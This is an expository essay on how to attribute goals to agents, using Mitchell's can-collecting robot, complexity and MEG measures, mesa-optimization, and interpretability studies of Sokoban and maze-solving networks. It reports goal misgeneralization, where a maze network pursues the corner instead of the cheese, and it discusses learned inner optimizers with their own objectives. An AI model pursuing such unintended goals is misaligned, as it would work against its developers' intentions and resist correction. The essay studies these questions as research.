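One program for producing a strategy to leave a maze gives a reward of 1 to the exit and a small penalty to every other square, then finds the strategy that earns the most reward. The part that picks out the exit is a few lines long and works for a maze of any size. Campolo takes "leave the maze" to be the agent's goal because it is a compressed form of the strategies for all these mazes. If the rewards varied from square to square with no pattern, the program would be about as long as a table listing the move for each square, and there would be no goal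 worth naming.

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. Suppose a 50,000-byte program trains a chess-playing network that takes up a billion bytes, and only 100 of the program's bytes define checkmate. The network's complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, even if the training takes a year. But this short description describes how the network was produced as much as what it aims at. Likewise, Mitchell's code and the right random seed would reproduce all 243 digits of Robby's strategy, though the code is surely longer than those digits.

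### Robby's table in bits

A choice among seven digits takes log<sub>2</sub> 7, or about 2.81, bits. An arbitrary table therefore takes

243 × log<sub>2</sub> 7 ≈ 682 bits

and its 128 usable entries take

128 × log<sub>2</sub> 7 ≈ 359 bits.

The smaller number is the fair one to beat, because the other 323 bits describe entries that the robot never uses in Mitchell's rooms.

The goal can be written as "Collect as many cans as possible in 200 actions, with a one-square view and no memory." This sentence has 86 characters, so at the usual 8 bits per character it takes 688 bits, slightly more than the full table. But English is very predictable. Claude Shannon estimated that it carries only about one bit per letter, so a good code might shorten the sentence to around 100 bits. The sentence and the table both assume a reader who knows the rules of the room.

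At that length, the goal could be wrong about 27 of the 128 entries and still be shorter than the table, even with the corrections included. Each correction takes 7 bits to identify the entry and 2.6 bits to specify which of the other six digits belongs there, and there are 259 bits to spare. These figures are rough, because for such a small robot the choice of programming language alone can change the lengths by more than the difference between them.

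The goal is a much shorter description than an arbitrary table, but it isn't necessarily the shortest one. Mitchell's hand-written strategy consists of three short rules that don't mention any outcome, and it could probably also fit in about 100 bits. A description of the evolved robot could start from rules like these, add "follow the wall when nothing is in sight", and list exceptions.

### Predicting the left-behind can

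The goal "collect cans" alone gives the wrong prediction for Robby's most interesting move. At position 32, there are cans in Robby's current square and in the squares to the west and south. The goal predicts that Robby will pick up the can in its current square, but it moves west instead.

The longer sentence can account for a move that "collect cans" predicts incorrectly, because it includes "as many as possible" and the robot's two limits. A robot that could see the whole room could clear this cluster in six actions whether or not it picked up this can first. A robot with a one-square view and no memory has a reason to leave the can on the floor as a marker.

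Explaining a move afterward is easier than predicting it. Mitchell knew both the robot's aim and its limits and still had not thought of the trick. Those limits don't make the trick necessary in this small cluster. If the robot picked up the middle can first and then emptied the western square, it would see no cans, and its table would move it east, bringing the southern can back into range. The evidence that the trick helps is its average effect over many rooms.

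To derive the digit at position 32 from the goal, an observer would have to find the whole table that scores best, because the best value for each digit depends on the others. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how much computation this takes. A person watching the robot could not do the calculation, so the shortest description may not be the most useful one.

### Larger rooms and wider views

Campolo distinguishes tables from goals partly on the grounds that someone who enlarges the environment has to extend a lookup table but can leave the goal unchanged. This is true of a table that lists states of the world. A 10 by 10 room has 100 positions for the robot and 2<sup>100</sup> arrangements of cans, or about 10<sup>32</sup> states. A 20 by 20 room has about 10<sup>123</sup>.

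Robby's table lists views instead of states, so the same 128 entries cover all 10<sup>123</sup> states. The table is already extremely compressed compared with a list of states, mostly because the robot's sensors are narrow. A description that stays the same length as the room grows is therefore weak evidence of a goal, since a lookup table can also stay the same length.

The contrast returns if the robot senses all eight surrounding squares as well as its own. The list of situations then has 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 entries and takes about 55,000 bits, while the sentence changes by a few words. If a genetic algorithm filled in that list and the sentence predicted most of the entries, the case for attributing a goal would be far stronger than it is for Robby.

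### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. They take two families of models, "devices" that map inputs to outputs and "agents" that act to reach a goal, and ask which family better predicts the moves of an object in a small grid. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>)

where M<sub>g</sub> is the average probability that the agents assign to the observed moves and M<sub>d</sub> the average that the devices assign to them.

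Their devices are tables much like Robby's. Each table gives one of four moves for every combination of what is in front of the object (six possibilities) and its last move (four), so it has 24 entries, and there are 4<sup>24</sup>, or nearly 300 trillion, possible tables. An agent has one of only four possible goals, each a coloured balloon at a fixed place. It usually takes the best route to its balloon but sometimes makes a mistake. Because the probability given to devices is spread over so many tables, a table is the more probable description only if it fits the moves much better than a goal does.

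The figures below are negative logarithms of the probability each family assigned to the moves, so lower is better.

| What the object did | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
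| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight route, the odds are over 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The method also attributes the clumsy route to the blue balloon to an agent, so it distinguishes having a goal from being good at reaching it. The result for changing balloons depends on using a model in which agents can change their minds. Without that model, the figure for agents rises to 92.1 and the method favours devices.

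Robby follows walls when it senses no cans, and here that behavior looks like a device's. One reason is that a single rule about turning at walls describes it well. Another is that the method can only find goals that somebody has listed, and the four listed goals did not include patrolling the edge or looking for something there.

The same formulas, applied to Robby's seven actions, show that the result also depends on how long the observer watches. Suppose the robot does the same thing every time it meets a certain situation. The devices assign the first move a probability of 1/7 and then learn. Over n visits, they assign all the moves together a probability of

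6! × n! / (n + 6)!

which for 100 visits costs 31 bits. An agent model that allows for slips 10% of the time pays 0.15 bits for each move the goal predicts, or 15 bits for 100 visits. If the goal predicts the wrong move, the price is log<sub>2</sub> 60, or 5.9 bits, every time, which comes to 590 bits.

The goal is therefore a good way to predict moves for someone who has just started watching and has seen few of the situations. The table catches up later, because an exception such as position 32 has to be added to it only once, while the goal gives the wrong prediction every time that situation comes up. This seems to fit Robby. "It's collecting cans" is the best thing to tell a newcomer, but it adds little for someone who has the string and can look moves up.

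Orseau and colleagues place two other systems on this scale. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, contains a network that plays at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. At 682 bits, Robby falls between the two, probably closer to the thermostat.

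### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They write the goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ ( log π<sub>β</sub>(action | situation) − log(1/number of actions) ) ]

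Here π is the agent's actual strategy, the sum runs over its decisions, and E<sub>π</sub> is the average over what happens when it follows π. The model strategy π<sub>β</sub> pursues U with competence β and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, it picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). It acts at random when β is zero and almost always takes the best action when β is very large. The observer may choose whichever β predicts the agent best, so an agent can get a positive score without being good at pursuing its goal.

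In their example, a mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it otherwise. Guessing at random gives an average log-probability of −0.69 and the best model gives −0.50, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

For Robby, the maximum per action is ln 7, or about 1.95. Suppose Robby stands on a lone can, and U is 1 if its next action collects the can and 0 otherwise.

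| What the robot does | MEG |
|---|---|
| Always picks up the can | 1.95 |
| Picks it up 80% of the time, otherwise chooses evenly among the other six actions | 1.09 |
| Chooses evenly among all seven actions | 0 |
| Never picks it up, chooses evenly among the other six | 0.15 |

In the second row, the best model has e<sup>β</sup>/(e<sup>β</sup> + 6) = 0.8, so β is about 3.2, and the score is log 7 + 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log(0.2/6). The score in the last row is positive because reliably avoiding an outcome is also evidence of a connection to it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this can make such scores negative.

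In the cluster at position 32, the robot's step west is either a failure or part of a nearly ideal performance, depending on the time scale of U. If U counts the cans collected by the next action, the step scores only 0.15, the same as a robot avoiding cans would. If U counts the cans collected after six actions, exactly six sequences collect all three, and the robot follows one of them. Its score is then 6 log 7 − log 6 = 9.88, out of a possible 11.68.

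Success at a hard goal is better evidence that a strategy pursues it than success at an easy one. MacDermott and colleagues put an agent in a grid of 4 by 10 squares beside a cliff and enlarged the target from one square to four. The agent always used the best strategy, but its goal-directedness score fell as the target grew, because more strategies would have done well. Collecting 48 cans out of 50 is hard, since the best of Mitchell's 200 random strings scored below zero.

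MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's actions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the agent scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. Robby's actions affect its points only through the cans it picks up, its failed attempts and its collisions. Its score for the tally of these events must be at least as high as its score for points, so the measure can never show that Robby pursues points and picks up cans only as a means to them.

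A MEG score describes behaviour only in the environment where someone measured it. Robby could score highly in Mitchell's rooms and close to zero in a corridor one square wide. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments which change the environment, like those of Kenton and colleagues, might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behaviour.

### Short but aimless

A short description isn't sufficient for a strategy to have a goal. A very short program can produce a strategy string of 243 zeros, but that strategy makes the robot hit the north wall 200 times from its starting corner, which hardly counts as pursuing a goal.

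Campolo agrees that an agent that always repeats one action has no goal, mainly because it does nothing to ensure it can keep performing the action. Another suggested reason is that the only aim one could attribute to such an agent concerns its own output, while a goal should concern the world. MEG builds this in by letting the observer define U over states of the room. The best candidate goal for the string of zeros is then something like "be next to the north wall". But once the robot is there, five of the seven actions are certain to keep it there, so this goal gives no reason to expect "move north" rather than the other four. The rule "always move north" is shorter and predicts every move.

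A goal should therefore have to beat the best rule, as it does in the method of Orseau and colleagues, and not just be short. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) reports a definition under which something does not count as an agent if a short formula describes its behaviour. This seems to contradict Campolo, but the two views are closer than they look, because agents are hard to describe by short rules about their moves, and a goal is worth citing when it is short and such rules are not.

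### A reward for every strategy

Every strategy is optimal for some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, construct one by assigning 1 to the action the strategy takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. If being optimal for some reward function were enough to count as pursuing a goal, even a strategy that took its actions from a table of random digits would count as pursuing one perfectly.

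The usual reply is that such a reward is too long. Stating it for Robby requires writing out the table, so the goal contains the same 359 bits. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complicated utility functions as a solution, but they exclude the agent's actions from the outcomes that U may refer to. They admit that the score depends heavily on this choice, and that every strategy without randomness gets the maximum score if U may refer to the agent's actions.

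Either reply rules out the trivial reward. It is harder to rule out a reward that is almost as short as the sensible one but means something quite different.

### A robot that hates cans

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who knows an agent's strategy perfectly and wants to know what the agent is after. They divide the strategy into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a strategy, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its mistakes. Many pairs produce Robby's table:

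- a planner that outputs this table whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action in the table;
- a planner that always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for each action in the table.

A short program can build any of these pairs of a goal and a decision procedure from the strategy, so they are all nearly as short as the shortest pair. Preferring simple explanations therefore doesn't rule them out.

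For any sensible pair of planner p and reward R, another pair produces the same behavior. Define −p as the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), and the two negations add very little to the program's length. Robby can be described as wanting cans and being good at getting them, or as wanting cans to stay on the floor and being very bad at leaving them there. Both descriptions predict the same moves, including the step west at position 32. MEG can't distinguish them either, because it gives the same score for U and −U.

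Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for programming languages in which the operations involved are short. They only conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is longer than the silly ones. Their main reason is that it must also specify where and how much the agent is biased, which the silly pairs do trivially. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* gives a simpler version of this reasoning, that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour does.

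One can object that even a very small difference in length matters. The twin has two extra negations, so a strict search for the shortest pair should find the plain version first. Physicists could also add a pair of cancelling changes to any theory, and they don't give up on simplicity because of that. The sensible pair could be complicated and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour, in which case the silly pairs would be slightly longer. This objection weakens the conjecture, but it relies heavily on a few bits that depend on the choice of language.

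The problem hardly matters for prediction, since the twins predict the same moves. Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes Dennett's stance, which is a way of predicting an agent, from his own aim of finding out what people prefer so that a machine can help them get it. A machine that chose the wrong twin would work against those preferences. Armstrong concludes that having certain preferences is an interpretation, not a fact about the world. A commenter named Veedrac replied that one can map temperatures onto numbers in many ways, including some that give hotter things lower numbers, yet some things are objectively hotter than others.

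Mitchell's genetic algorithm takes a scoring rule and returns a strategy for Robby, so it is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Unlike a person's planner, it has code that anyone can read. If the scoring were reversed, the algorithm would breed robots that leave cans alone. This rules out the twin, which pairs the reversed scoring with a planner that minimizes reward, but only for the algorithm and the robot together. The finished strategy table has no place to insert a different reward, so no experiment on the table alone could separate Robby's skill from its goal.

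### The eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They object to MEG in particular and also reject attempts to infer goals from an agent's internal states.

In some of their cases, the agent cannot affect whether the goal is achieved. If there is no cheese in the mouse's grid, all strategies do equally well at getting it. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG gives zero in the first case, as it would for Robby and cans in a room without cans. Rajcic and Søgaard find this unsatisfactory because every behaviour then gets the same score. But MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of evidence, and an empty room provides no evidence about whether Robby is pursuing cans. The black hole case is harder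 because, as Rajcic and Søgaard observe, the score may depend on whether the model represents the mouse's choices as affecting the outcome.

Their objection about granularity is more serious. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and it might or might not still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. One can always add another condition to the goal, and in a given grid the versions may predict the same moves. The history of selection does not settle this question for Robby's cans either. The cluster at position 32 adds the choice between one action and six, which moves the score from nearly the lowest possible to nearly the highest.

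They also doubt that the method can handle several agents that respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese, predicting one requires modeling what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Robby does not face this difficulty because it is alone in its room.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They accept that such measures may still be useful if people state the assumptions behind them. On that reading, they differ little from Orseau and colleagues, who call their own probability subjective. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that whether a system has agency depends on a frame of reference.

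A question can have a right answer within a frame even if the answer changes from one frame to another. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track, and both figures are matters of fact. Once an observer fixes the rooms, the time scale and the outcomes that count, Robby's score can be calculated, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer one frame to another. Dennett would probably not think such a reason is needed, since he holds that two observers can find different patterns in the same behaviour and both use them successfully.

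The choice to judge an agent by what it could know does seem justified. When Robby walks away from a can two squares off, an observer who can see the whole room will think it careless, but Robby cannot sense a can at that distance. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges behaviour against the agent's beliefs as well as the facts. It also lists what an observer would need to identify a goal from behaviour alone: the agent must see everything relevant, pursue its goal optimally and keep doing so in new environments, and the observer must be able to design those environments. Only the last of these conditions holds in Robby's case.

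There is still no agreed definition to settle such choices. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on the subject, calls the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents but treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work still to do. A definition based on behaviour alone also could not distinguish Robby's table from a robot that worked out the same moves by comparing possible plans, because both would get exactly the same score.

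## Goals represented or searched for inside the agent

On one view, a system pursues a goal only if something inside it represents an outcome and guides its choices. By this standard, a robot that compares plans can have a goal even if a table that produces the same moves has none. A thermostat roughly qualifies, because its dial represents a temperature the room may not have yet and the device acts on the difference. Robby's table has no equivalent of the dial. The robot's sensors register cans that are there now, and no digit in the table represents a room without cans.

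In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's purpose, the result that some process shaped it to produce, from its goal, what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no such search. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs and found one that worked.

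Robby's step west at position 32, where it leaves a can on the floor, can be checked against each part of the definition.

1. The robot would need several possibilities to search. In fact it turns its five readings into the number 32 and reads one digit, without considering the other six actions. A computer might scan the list from the top to find position 32, but that is a search for the matching situation and not for a good action.
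2. Each possibility would need a score. The digits are only labels, so a 5 is no better than a 3, and the table contains no estimate of how many cans an action leads to.
3. An objective inside the robot would have to supply the scores. The 10 points for a can and the two fines are in Mitchell's simulator, and she could delete them after the last generation without changing a single move.
4. The action would have to depend on the scores, and there are none.

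Hubinger and colleagues explicitly exclude tables from their definition of an optimizer, because a table learns its output for each input separately. The genetic algorithm meets the definition because it compares 200 strings at a time using a fitness function written into its code. They call a process like this a *base optimizer*, and any optimizer it produces a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below". In their view, natural selection produced both plants, which follow rules that worked for their ancestors, and people, who search for plans of their own.

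The paper concedes in a footnote that nobody knows whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective, so a system might pursue a goal without searching.

### A planner copied into a table

Suppose a second robot has the same sensors as Robby and a short planning program. The program models a room containing only what the sensors detect. For each of the seven actions, it simulates taking that action and then following Mitchell's hand-written rules for five more actions. It counts the cans collected, averages over any random moves, and picks the action with the highest average, using a fixed rule to break ties.

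At position 32, with cans underfoot, to the west and to the south, the program gets these results.

| First action | Average number of cans after six actions |
|---|---|
| Move west | 3 |
| Move south | 3 |
| Pick up | 2.5 |
| Move at random | 2.5 |
| Move north, move east or stay put | 2 |

If the planner breaks ties in favor of west, it leaves the can on the floor, as Robby does. But the planner chose this action by comparing seven possibilities against an objective, so it is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

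The planner's choice depends only on its view. Each of the four neighbouring squares can have three contents and the robot's own square two, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 possible views in any room. The engineer runs the planner once on each view, records its answers and loads them into a third robot, which only looks them up. The planner and the copy will always do the same thing if they are in the same room and their random moves turn out the same. This holds even in corridors and rooms with extra walls, because the planner also supplied the table's entries for those views.

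Only the planner, not the copy, is an optimizer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* makes a similar distinction for simple computing machines. A deterministic machine, which has only one possible next state at each step, can emulate a non-deterministic one, making it non-deterministic in its behaviour but not in its mechanism.

Adam Shimi, who writes about AI alignment, has defended the opposite view, that two systems which always behave alike are equally goal-directed whatever they contain. People ask whether an AI system is goal-directed because they want to know whether it will be safe and how well it will perform, and both depend on what it does. Shimi accepts that internal structure can be useful evidence, since nobody can observe a system's behaviour in every possible environment, and inspecting the structure may be the only practical way to predict it. He later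 called some of his writing on the subject confused, but *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* keeps the central claim that the real concern is a range of possible behaviours. He points out that even a structural definition would have to specify what the structure makes the system do.

One critic objected that even if safety depends only on behaviour, goal-directedness could be one of the causes of behaviour, and a cause need not be defined by its effects. Another compared goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps predict whether they will throw a punch, but people can be angry without punching anyone, and they can pretend to be angry. Shimi accepted that his argument from prediction probably failed, but he still wanted to treat two systems with the same behaviour alike.

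The critic who brought up anger also thought the case too far-fetched to shape anyone's concept of a goal, because nobody will meet two generally intelligent systems that behave identically but think differently. That seems right for capable agents, since a planner that could see Robby's whole room would face about 10<sup>32</sup> states, and no computer could store a table that long. But if the robot sees only five squares, the engineer could write out the table copy in an afternoon.

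The two robots differ in how easily the engineer can change their behavior. He can make the planner avoid cans just by changing the sign of its objective, but he has to replace the copy's entries one by one, and he needs the planner or something like it to work out the new ones. Shimi's view is enough to predict what the robots will do in a room, but it leaves out this difference, which matters to anyone who might have to correct one of them.

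### Whose length to count

The planner and its copy also help explain a disagreement between Michele Campolo, who treats a goal as a short description of a strategy, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes gave the earlier example of a chess network and the much shorter program that trains it, and asked which of the two lengths was the agent's complexity. He was thinking of the algorithm that runs while the agent plays. By that measure, a program that searches for its moves is short, because it needs little more than the rules and the definition of checkmate, while the trained network is enormous.

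Campolo's measure ignores running time, so it assigns the network the same length as the training program. Byrnes noticed this and added that, with unlimited time and storage, training a new agent on a googol of a searching agent's answers can produce an equivalent agent that doesn't search.

The planner and its copy have the same strategy, so Campolo's measure must give them the same complexity. It is therefore a measure of behaviour, even though he introduced it with a contrast between lookup tables and agents that have goals. Byrnes's count does separate the two robots, but not in the expected direction. The copy's 162 entries take

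162 × log<sub>2</sub> 7 ≈ 455 bits,

which is the space of 57 characters of ordinary text. The planner's program has to include the rules of the room, and it would be hard to write those in 57 characters of any common programming language. For a robot this small, the searching version is the longer one.

### When selection favours search

Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour search when search is a compact way to produce good behaviour. An agent can get through one long maze by storing either every turn or a general method for finding paths. If the maze is long enough, the method takes less space, so a training process biased towards short programs may produce an agent that searches for paths, even if that maze is the only one used in training.

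The same would be true of Robby if it could see all eight surrounding squares. A table for its 3<sup>8</sup> × 2 = 13,122 possible views would take about 4,600 bytes, while the planner would need only a few more lines of code. Mitchell's genetic algorithm still could not produce a planner, because it can only rearrange and replace digits in a string.

Hubinger and colleagues also have an argument from diversity. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different strategy. Selection can supply P bits of improvement, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. It can spend f(x) of these bits on building an agent that supplies x bits by its own search in whatever situation it meets. What remains is spread over all N situations, so the total for each one is

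(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If every bit of search costs selection c bits to build, then f(x) = cx, and the total becomes

P/N + x(1 − c/N).

More search raises this total only if N is greater than c. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Robby's cans can be arranged in 2<sup>100</sup> ways, but a single table does well in nearly all of them, so N is close to 1. An environment can therefore have many states without selection favoring search.

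*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that the argument from compression ignores running time. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, makes many small adjustments to a computation whose size is fixed in advance. The essay considers a hypothetical network limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. If the network uses some of that capacity to evaluate options it will reject, it has less left for a better set of direct responses. Robby's planner would simulate at least 42 actions (seven options of six steps each) before every real one, while the copy looks up a single digit.

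Hubinger and colleagues partly agree, since they expect a penalty on running time to work against search. The essay concedes that search may do better in randomly generated mazes, which may have no regularities for direct responses to exploit. It also concedes that evolution may favour search more than gradient descent does, because a genome is too small to specify a brain in detail. The objection does not apply to devices like the thermostat, which represent an outcome without comparing options.

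In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed the essay's idea of search, arguing that listing options and testing each is only the crudest form. He uses the term for a process that takes a description of any problem from a broad class and returns a good plan, which it may find mostly by breaking the problem into parts. The essay's author thinks that people solve problems in a way that is "not very search-like", because they may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities. The two therefore disagree partly about what "search" means. Robby's planner clearly searches by the author's standard, but this is doubtful by Wentworth's, because collecting cans is the only problem it can solve.

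### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Arguments about what training favours can't show what a particular network does. The best evidence so far comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained neural networks to play Sokoban by trial and error, without building in a planning procedure or a model of the game. The networks rivalled programs that have both. Giving a network extra time, by feeding it the opening position ten times before it moved, raised its solve rate by 4.7%. Robby could not benefit from a pause, because it would read the same digit afterwards.

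In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of a network of this kind, which played on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

To look for plans, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the network's internal activity at each square. One kind of probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both kinds could also predict "never". Over 1,000 test games, these probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed something about its later moves.

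The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists largely of examples. In one, the decoded plan first takes a box along an obvious but blocked route, then changes to a longer one. In a more systematic test, the decoded plans became more accurate on average when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps.

For the last condition, the researchers built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. Half tested the player's own movement, and half tested how it pushed boxes. The player normally takes the short route. The researchers then altered the network's activity directly, adding the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the player took the long route in 98.8% of the movement levels and pushed the box along it in 80.6% of the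 box levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random patterns of similar size. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random patterns.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the plan without probes in another network of the same design, trained on 10-by-10 boards. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, the numbers concern future movement. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the player will push it to the right. Erasing what these 59 channels stored from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still lowered the rate by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

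The network builds a plan roughly as follows.

1. It marks short pieces of route next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Connections between the channels extend these pieces a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour going straight on over turning.
3. An obstacle puts a negative number at the end of a piece. The same connections carry that number back along the route and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative.
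4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to modify the network. They multiplied the strength of the route-extending connections by 1.4, and the network solved a level of 40 by 40 squares. They could not easily have done this by watching the player.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers which act in an environment do exist. The case for search is strong, because the network holds several routes at once and drops the worse ones. The explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues require is harder to find. Some channels record where the targets are, and the numbers in the path channels work somewhat like scores. Training also penalized the network 0.1 points for every step, but the numbers in the path channels don't reflect a route's length. The network usually prefers the shorter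 route only because its two ends meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The preference for short routes is therefore like Robby's habit of leaving cans as markers, in that it affects behaviour but isn't recorded separately anywhere.

Taufeeque and colleagues also could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They studied one network in detail, although they found the same main mechanisms in four others. The network is also unusually well suited to the puzzle, since its internal grids match the board and it repeats its computation before every move. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

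### Moving the cheese inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network in which researchers could edit what looks like a goal. The network, which has 3.5 million parameters, had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to the corner anyway, an error known as goal misgeneralization.

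"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" examines about 5,000 mazes in which a neural network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Three measurements of distance predicted the network's choice 82.4% of the time, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The paper concludes that the network has more than one goal and that the maze's layout affects which one it pursues.

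The network has 128 channels about halfway through, and 11 of them track the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues replaced the activity of these 11 channels with activity recorded in another maze. The network's preferred move at the point of choice changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to affect the network mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

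Next, they set just one of the 32,768 activations at this stage of the network to +5.5, as if the cheese were at the corresponding square. The network often went to that square instead of to the real cheese. This didn't work for every square, and squares far from the network's usual path to the top right corner were harder to steer it to. Moving the actual cheese steered the network better than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

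Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal. The maze experiment is good evidence that the network uses its record of the cheese's position, but weaker evidence that anything in the network stands for *getting* the cheese. In Dretske's terms, the channels look more like a belief about the cheese than a desire for it. A record of where something is can steer even an agent like Robby, which neither searches nor represents an outcome. If nothing is in sight and an experimenter makes the western sensor read "can", the robot looks up position 4 instead of position 1 and walks west.

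The path channels in the Sokoban network are a better candidate for what the structural view requires, because they represent pushes that have not happened yet. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions more generally to separate systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilize information about a goal. The trick with Robby's sensor suggests that such tests must distinguish information about a goal from information about the current state of the world.

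### World models

An agent that compares plans by their results must be able to predict those results. Rodney Brooks, whose student built the can-collecting robot Herbert, doubted that intelligent behaviour requires such prediction and said that the world is its own best model. Robby fits this view, since it uses a can on the floor in place of a memory.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that agents of a certain kind cannot do without one. The agents in their theorem take instructions. Someone gives the agent a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, and it chooses actions in light of that goal and what has happened so far. The agent need not be perfect. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its permitted failure rate. Let P be the true probability that an action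 leads from one state to another. Then anyone who can question the agent can calculate an estimate P̂ from its choices, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse on icy ground ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75. The mouse could be asked to choose between slipping at most k times in 100 steps and slipping more than k times. A competent mouse chooses whichever is more likely, so the value of k at which it switches goals shows how slippery the ice is. If the permitted failure rate is 10%, the formula bounds the error in this estimate at about 0.20 for sequences of 11 subgoals and 0.06 for sequences of 101.

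The theorem doesn't apply to Robby, mainly because Robby's table has no input for a goal, so nobody can give it a choice between goals. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, while Robby sees only five squares. And it assumes that every state can be reached from every other, but cans removed from Robby's room never come back. Sokoban also violates this last assumption, because a box pushed into a corner stays there, so the evidence for planning in those networks can't rely on the theorem.

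*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. It also shows that the result applies to less capable agents, since goals built from only two alternatives contain enough information. This removes one of the obstacles to applying the result to Robby, but his strategy still lacks the required input.

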